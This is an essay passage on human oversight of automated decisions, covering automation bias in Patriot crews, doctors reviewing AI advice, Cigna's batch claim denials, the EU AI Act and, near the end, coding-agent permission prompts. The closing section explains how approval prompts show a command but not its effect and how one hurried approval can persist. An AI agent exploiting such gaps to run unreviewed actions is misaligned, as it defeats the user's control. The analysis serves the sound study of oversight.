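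Scharre writes that the Army has corrected the problems that led to the shootdowns, and he credits people with preventing many more. Operators could halt the system once they saw it was failing, while a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept firing at friendly aircraft. This is plausible, but people stopped the failure only after the first deaths. Commanders did much of this through the standby order and by withdrawing firing authority, and the standby order did not save White.

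Hawley, writing a year after Scharre, was more pessimistic. He thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted Patriot could be wrong. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not practised.

Hawley still supported automatic engagement against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators. Like Bainbridge, he doubted that people could be relied on to watch a machine through long quiet periods and then step in within seconds. After 35 years with Patriot, he had concluded that expecting this of them was in many respects unreasonable, and he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for such a job.

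## Doctors checking advice from AI

Doctors have years of training and usually several minutes to decide, whereas Patriot crews had little training and only seconds. Experiments on doctors therefore test whether expertise and time are enough to catch a machine's errors. In most of these experiments, the machine gives advice and the doctor then writes the answer. There is no approval step, but rejecting wrong advice has much the same effect as a veto, as in the flight simulator.

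### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

When the AI's suggested grade was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. The radiologists may have caught more of the AI's errors than these last three figures show, because they could reject a wrong grade and still choose another wrong one. The very experienced group had only five members, according to *AI Bias May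 Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

The wrong suggestions probably did less harm than the drop implies. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how they would have graded the 12 mammograms alone. If the very experienced group would have got 60% of them right unaided, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The rest of the drop would be due to the help they got from correct suggestions, or to a difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms.

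In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) in 20 scans, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had made an error of its own, marking something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

Without the software, the three inexperienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the marked spot was not an aneurysm. With it, they were certain in 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The number of certain readings fell from 18 to 14 for the three moderately experienced readers, which could be chance, and stayed at 19 for the three very experienced readers.

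Three readers are too few to show that experts are immune, but the contrast with the mammography experiment may have a real cause. An expert can look at a marked vessel and recognise a harmless loop. A suggested grade is harder to check, because the radiologist has to grade the whole image again. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that advice helps most when it points to something a doctor can inspect easily, and less when checking it takes as much reasoning as deciding from scratch. This resembles Bainbridge's point that a person cannot check a computer's decision by remaking it in real time.

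The inexperienced readers also gained most from the aneurysm software. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Withholding the software to protect them from false alarms would have led to more missed aneurysms.

False alarms would be far more common in ordinary use than in this experiment. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have an aneurysm and that the software flags 91.2% of those who do and 16.5% of those who don't. On these figures, only about one in ten flagged scans would contain an aneurysm. (They say one in nine, but they divided the true alarms by the false ones instead of by all alarms.) A radiologist would have to reject about nine alarms for every one accepted, which should at least discourage blind trust.

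### Which kind of experience protects

Doctors trained in the specialty seem much less likely to be misled by wrong AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists reviewed 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. About half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. Early-stage trainees chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. For trainees who had completed a breast-imaging rotation, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

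For malignant cases with a falsely low estimate, the early group's accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Their median confidence in wrong estimates was 3 on a five-point scale, against 1 for the advanced group, so the advanced trainees had apparently recognised many of the errors. But the wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, which someone who knows the field could notice more easily than a subtle mistake. The trainees also read descriptions written by ChatGPT instead of interpreting images themselves.

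Radiologists are sometimes right to overrule AI. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 cases where at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the software, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. This is good evidence that a majority's disagreement deserves attention, but it doesn't show what share of the software's errors radiologists catch, because it leaves out every error that most of them shared with the software.

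An AI system can also mislead doctors when it fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Similarly, the students whose aid did not alert them to an event did worse than people with no aid. Kim and colleagues did not test for this effect, but many of their readers trusted the software to find every aneurysm.

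Some of this deference may not be specific to AI. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Doctors might therefore check a respected colleague's advice no more carefully than an AI's, though the colleague may be wrong less often.

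### Advice from a chatbot

Knowing about AI may protect doctors from its errors less than knowing about breast cancer does. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

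These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, these physicians scored about 28 points lower on each of them.

The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained physicians for comparison. It also had no group without AI. The comparison group received correct recommendations, so some of the 14-point difference may come from correct advice helping that group, as in the mammography experiment, rather than from errors misleading the other group.

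Dratsch suggested showing doctors how confident an AI system is in each output, and *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* makes a similar proposal for pathologists. Qazi's group tested a version of this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians with AI training. All could consult recommendations for six cases, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw two cues. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other rated the particular recommendation with a number and a traffic-light colour.

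Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The case-specific rating is probably more useful than the general reminder, which, like the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, does not show which recommendations need attention. But the physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

The rating may also work less well on natural errors than on errors researchers inserted. Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a copy of the trial's registration, explains that three language models from different companies rated each recommendation. One was GPT-5.1, which had also generated the recommendations. It could rate an inserted error fairly because it had not made that error, but it would be less likely to detect its own mistake. The other two models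 might make the same mistake if they had been trained on similar material. A green light on a wrong recommendation could then make physicians less careful than no light would.

Physicians can also do worse by ignoring a chatbot. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

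### Two measures of reliance

A good reviewer accepts right advice and resists wrong advice, but an average score combines the two. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured them separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 physicians who work in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. A physician first answered alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then keep or change the original answer.

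Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The published counts allow a fuller breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

When a physician was initially wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%), a rate called "relative AI reliance". When the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%), a rate called "relative self-reliance". An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both. Someone who always followed CORA would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always ignored it would do the reverse.

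Average accuracy could rise despite the mistakes because physicians had many more chances to gain than to lose. CORA was right and the physician wrong 171 times, but the opposite happened only 48 times. The physicians corrected 110 answers and spoiled 23, a net gain of 87 out of 736, or 11.8 percentage points. (In six of the 23, CORA had agreed with the right answer that the physician abandoned, so those may have been slips.)

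If the physicians had given up all 48 of the right answers that CORA contradicted, their accuracy would still have risen, to 78.4%. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would consider the tool a success and could not tell that its doctors had stopped catching errors. The more accurate the AI becomes, the less average accuracy depends on whether doctors resist its mistakes.

CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so physicians who always copied it would have scored 87.5%, about five points higher than they did. They answered correctly in 31 decisions where CORA was wrong, but incorrectly in 67 where it was right. If every mistake were equally harmful, the check would have done more harm than good. But some medical mistakes are far more harmful than others, and we can't tell from exam questions whether the errors that physicians caught were the dangerous ones.

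Relative self-reliance also makes an approval step look more effective than it is, because it counts only cases in which the reviewer already had the right answer. Of all 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong, the physicians ended with the right answer in 34%. They never did so when their initial answer was also wrong. Someone who approves an action usually sees the machine's proposal first and may never form an independent answer.

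Hospitals could collect these figures themselves. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the doctor's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, to show when doctors switch from a right answer to a wrong one. This takes extra time, and someone must later establish the right answer, but it reveals much more than counting how often doctors agree with the AI.

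### Citations that appear to support a wrong answer

Designers add citations so that users can check an answer, and the citations in Chanda's experiment helped physicians recognise good advice. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched in 76.9% of cases if at least one citation seemed to support CORA, and in 34% if none did. Apparent support was a useful sign that CORA was right, since among questions rated by three physicians, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most saw support and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

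The same clue was unreliable when CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when a citation did. They did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease and drug but did not establish the answer.

Deferring to CORA in those cases was still reasonable. When a citation seemed supportive and only one side was right, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. A physician could not tell which of the two groups a case belonged to. But a reviewer is there to catch the AI's errors in cases like those 23, and a rule that works well on average can still fail in them.

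The 8 of 23 figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answer may have read the passages more generously. That doubt would then explain both the rating and the change of mind. The researchers recommend an experiment that could settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and missing citations.

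Citations are better evidence than a machine's own explanation, since people wrote the guidelines and textbooks without knowing what CORA would answer. But CORA selected which passages to show, and the same language model that wrote its answers also highlighted the relevant sentences. The physicians were told not to look anything up elsewhere. A doctor who searched a guideline independently might find a paragraph that contradicts the answer, which a system that retrieves supporting passages could easily leave out.

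Chanda's experiment had no group that reconsidered each question without CORA, so some of the 11.8-point improvement may have come from a second look. But CORA's errors were its own and occurred in only 12.5% of decisions, which is a clear advantage over most of the other experiments. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the main set of mammograms, and Qazi's group planted errors in half of the cases. As in the flight simulators, such frequent errors give people more reason to be suspicious than they would have in practice. On the other hand, doctors in a clinic can check advice by ordering another test or asking a colleague.

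### What happens in clinics

The largest trial of doctors working with AI had more favourable results. According to Sánchez, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the reading workload fell by 44%.

If readers had begun to overlook large numbers of cancers that the AI missed, more cancers should have surfaced between screenings. The rate of such cancers was no worse with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. This is reassuring about the net effect, and it is stronger evidence than an eye-tracking experiment with ten readers and a set of cases chosen to contain many errors. But both findings can be right, since the AI may cause readers to miss some cancers while helping them find a larger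 number. Similarly, the students with an aid scored better overall but missed more of what it failed to flag.

A poor system can also go unnoticed in routine use. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who see one alert at a time cannot easily work out these rates, so even if they handle each alert sensibly, they may not know how far to trust the next one.

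Replies to patients' messages come closer to a true approval step. The AI drafts a reply, but only a clinician can send it. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, reported in 2024 that 58% of GPT-4's drafts were acceptable as they stood and that 7% would have been unsafe if left unedited.

Clinicians do not seem to send AI-drafted replies to patients without checking them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that overall use of the drafts was only 19.4%. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting sent 919 messages and started from the AI's draft in 58% of them, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only about a quarter of all the messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through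 patient portals* found low use in real pilots and a near-universal need for editing.

These figures have the same limitation as an approval rate. A clinician may discard a draft because it is unsafe, or because it is long-winded and typing two sentences is quicker. The records do not show how many unsafe drafts clinicians sent. Low use does suggest that clinicians readily reject AI text when they lose almost nothing by doing so, a condition that did not hold for the students steering an aircraft.

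The most encouraging figure comes from *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that turns speech into medical records. It reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians are unusually well placed to check such notes because they can normally compare them with their memory of what they said. Errors were also so common that reviewers had little reason to assume a draft was clean. Even so, the paper warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, since the reader has to notice what is missing.

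Studies in clinics can also track doctors' skills over months, which short experiments cannot. Budzyń and colleagues, whose work Sánchez summarises, studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. This fits Bainbridge's prediction that people lose skills they stop practising. But the researchers did not assign AI at random, so differences in the patients or the season may account for some of the change. The doctors may also have kept their skill but become less vigilant. Either way, a doctor may check AI's advice less well after a year of working with it than on the first day.

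Fear of blame can keep even a skilled doctor from rejecting AI advice they doubt. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. By September 2026, the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims that named AI as a possible factor. Ordering another scan is often the safest choice for the doctor, even one who is confident that the AI is wrong and the patient would be better off without the scan.

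## Officials and company reviewers who must sign off on automated decisions

In many offices, a computer sorts an insurance claim, benefit application or loan request, and an employee must sign off on the outcome. This is an approval step in the strict sense, but the employer decides how fast the reviewer works, and the reviewer usually never meets the person harmed by a mistake.

### Cigna's claims system

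Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, handles some claims with a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in March 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna lists the illnesses for which it accepts particular tests and treatments. If a claim's diagnosis doesn't match the list, the computer marks the claim for denial.

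Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna sends the marked claims to its own doctors, known as medical directors. Former employees said these doctors signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that average speed.

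Cigna's computer proposes denying the claim, so a reviewer stops an error by having the claim paid. Nobody has published a catch rate, because nobody outside Cigna knows how many denials were wrong. The doctors' speed limits what they could have checked. A doctor could judge one combination of test and diagnosis and apply the answer to 50 identical claims, but ProPublica does not report that Cigna grouped its batches this way. Even if it did, the doctor would miss any patient with an unusual reason for having the test.

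Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. One case can't establish an error rate, but this refusal stood until an independent reviewer read the medical record and overturned it, seven months after the test.

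The savings depended on reviewers signing denials quickly. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the design of PxDx, said Cigna used to pay many cheap claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. According to former executives, processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, so an ordinary review of each claim would have cost more than it saved.

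A Cigna medical director who did catch errors says her employer discouraged it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Debby Day found the wrong name, body part or disease in files that Cigna's nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file, avoiding an almost certain denial. She says her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. This is one side of an employment dispute, but Cigna did track every minute its doctors spent on these decisions.

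### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called the 2023 reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes, and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. In a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company added that only a small subset of services goes through the process.

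Cigna (2025) also denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which summarises both sides' cases, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could approve a denial if they agreed with it. Nobody could read all this in 1.2 seconds, so either the figure or Cigna's description must be wrong for a typical claim.

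Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the patients' direct claim for benefits but allowed some other claims to proceed. Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their other claims, because Cigna presented evidence that their bills had never gone through PxDx and they offered no evidence to the contrary.

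But the judge rejected one of Cigna's main defences. Under the insurance plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx complied because doctors used it to make the denials. The judge found that the plans' plain language does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

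The lawsuit is still in progress. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties filed on 24 August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers were questioning witnesses. The parties proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, with the last brief on that request due in March 2027. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

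### What the law asks of the person who signs

The California law at issue in the case allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional with the relevant competence, to deny care as medically unnecessary. It sets no minimum standard for how carefully that person must make the decision. A stricter state law, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let an AI tool make such denials and requires the professional to consider the patient's medical history and circumstances.

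European data protection law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having a person sign off on each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender formally makes the decision.

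The EU's AI Act says more about what a reviewer must be able to do. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
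- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These duties depend on the risks and the setting. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

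Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. In Skitka's flight simulator, pairs working together caught no more errors than people working alone. But separate checks should reduce the temptation to leave the work to a colleague, especially if the second person doesn't know what the first one concluded.

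None of these requirements applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a European trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

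Even in Europe, a process like PxDx might fall outside Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act's introduction excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which may describe a list matching tests to diagnoses. An exemption would not make a signature on a batch of 50 denials any more reliable.

### What Article 14 leaves untested

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum catch rate or time per decision, and it does not expressly require anyone to test reviewers with planted errors at their normal workload. A company could therefore give its reviewers a clear display, an override button and a lesson on automation bias without ever finding out whether they stop wrong decisions.

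The AI Act makes a system's provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong directives after learning about the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context, because the organisation using the system controls some causes of the bias, such as workload. They also expect the duty to be difficult to enforce. A regulator can check whether a manual mentions automation bias much more easily than whether a reviewer was aware of it when signing.

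The requirement may also make other people less careful. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine. Others stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice. A third group demands "meaningful" human involvement, for example by requiring officials to understand the system.

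According to Green, each approach assumes people have an ability that the evidence does not show they have. An organization can comply with a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on them superficially. Letting people depart from automated advice helps only if they can tell good advice from bad, and people in experiments have followed wrong advice and overruled right advice. Explanations and training, the usual ways to make human involvement meaningful, have not reliably solved this problem.

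From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but the digital-rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. That rate would be acceptable only if the software made errors about as rarely, which seems unlikely because it judged people by a short questionnaire.

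Green also claims that ineffective oversight does harm because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, partly because judges were free to disagree with the score. If judges can't tell when the score is wrong, that freedom is a poor reason for allowing its use. Oversight also lets the agency and the software's seller blame the official who made the final decision.

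Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 10% of eligible applicants, and reviewers catch 35% of these errors, the same rate as the students in Skitka's first experiment. The share wrongly refused falls to 6.5%, so the review helps. But applicants are worse off if the agency chose this system over one with a 5% error rate because people would be checking it.

Green's argument is weakest on how often this happens. Its support is a set of examples, which cannot show what an agency or court would have done without the promise of oversight. It might have rejected the system or automated the decision completely. The claim that people cannot provide this oversight is also too strong if it covers every setting, since reviewers with good evidence do catch errors.

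Green's proposal holds up against both objections. Agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification before the agency could adopt the system. Green calls this "institutional oversight". Officials would still review individual cases, but agencies could no longer just assume that those officials will catch the errors.

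### Experiments on officials and professionals

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some had an AI that discriminated, and others had one programmed to be fair.

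The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, though the professionals' own biases still affected those decisions. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

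The result is bad news for oversight, but the reviewers may not have been careless, because discrimination is often invisible in a single case. Suppose an AI recommends 60% of men and 50% of equally qualified women. A reviewer who sees 20 of each would see about 12 men and 10 women recommended, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. A reviewer approving decisions one at a time usually can't detect the pattern, though an audit of thousands of decisions could reveal it.

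*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias. Participants made a fictional personnel decision about teachers, with a prediction attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. Other information gave them reason to doubt the prediction. The second and third experiments also tested for "selective adherence", which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group, such as an ethnic minority.

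| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the human expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| Second | 904 members of the public | No | Yes |
| Third | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

These experiments found no special deference to algorithms, but they do not show that people resist wrong advice. The participants may have deferred just as much to the human expert, as doctors did in the experiment that Sánchez cites. It makes little difference to someone harmed by a wrong decision whether the reviewer put too much trust in a computer or in advice generally.

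Selective adherence appeared among members of the public but not among the civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made the civil servants more alert. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, and the government had resigned over it in January 2021. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test civil servants before the scandal for comparison.

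Real bail decisions in Kentucky provide some support for selective adherence. A 2011 reform made release without money bail the recommended default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. The judges were not deferring blindly to the score, but their overrides made outcomes less equal.

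The most encouraging field evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these with the scores the system should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

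The hotline staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. The fault arose during ordinary work and was not planted by researchers, which avoids the problem of artificial errors. The staff would not necessarily notice a flaw in the model itself, such as a tendency to overrate the risk in poor families, because it would shift many scores in the same direction while each still looked plausible.

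### Appeals, context and someone who must answer

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person in an automated decision. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish nine roles, including justifying a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. They argue that lawmakers should specify which role they want a person to fill, since someone well placed for one may be useless in another. A reviewer who catches few errors may therefore still be valuable in a different role.

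This reply to Green is strongest for appeals. A patient who appeals can add facts the computer never had, and the complaint gives the reviewer a specific reason to examine the decision. Van Terheyden's independent reviewer had the medical record and did not work for Cigna. The medical director who first signed the denial worked for Cigna and did not have the record. Former Cigna doctors said the claims marked for denial lacked basic information such as the patient's gender.

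Appeals can't replace a sound first decision if few people use them. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If patients with wrongly denied claims appealed at that rate, 95% of the errors would remain even if every appeal succeeded. Patients with a good case may appeal more often, but many would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than spend months disputing it.

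### Blame for the person who approved

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes a "moral crumple zone" as a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled. Elish compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology and the company behind it.

When a reviewer approves an automated system's mistake, the public may blame the reviewer more than the system. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about fictional crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less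 than the human. Both also make errors in a failed approval step, since the machine proposes something wrong and the person fails to stop it. But people might judge a tired claims reviewer more leniently than a driver.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. An advisory review can record a rejection without preventing the action, whereas a rejection at an effective gate changes what the system can do next. Jarmak would assign responsibility only where control exists. Sterz and colleagues also require that the reviewer know enough to see what is wrong.

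So far, the signatures have not protected Cigna from patients' lawsuits. The patients sued the company instead of the doctors who signed, and the judge refused to treat a doctor's click as proof that a doctor had decided. The doctors still have reason to worry, because their names are on the denial letters and ProPublica published several of them. According to Day, a medical director who took the time to avoid mistakes could get in trouble for working too slowly.

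## Programmers approving the commands of coding agents

Programmers who supervise coding agents seem better placed to catch errors than Cigna's medical directors were. They set their own pace, they can usually read the commands they approve, and a bad command can destroy their own work. But they also want the task finished, and they may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day.

In a coding agent, the language model proposes an action, such as changing a file or running a command, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. A session can include hundreds of these steps. The agent normally works with the user's access rights, so it can delete anything the user can.

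### What a permission prompt shows

Anthropic's Claude Code has a manual mode in which it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands that only read, such as one that lists the files in a folder, run without approval.

The documentation shows the prompt that appears when an agent tries to run a project's tests. It contains a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and four answers, three of which approve the command. The user can approve it once, approve it and stop Claude Code from asking about similar commands, approve it and let an automated reviewer handle later requests, or refuse. If the user chooses not to be asked again about a command, Claude Code saves a rule for later sessions in the same project, so one hurried approval can still let commands run without a prompt months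 later.

The approval prompt shows the agent's command but not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file `setup.py`. Even an expert who understands the command has to open the file to know what the command will do.

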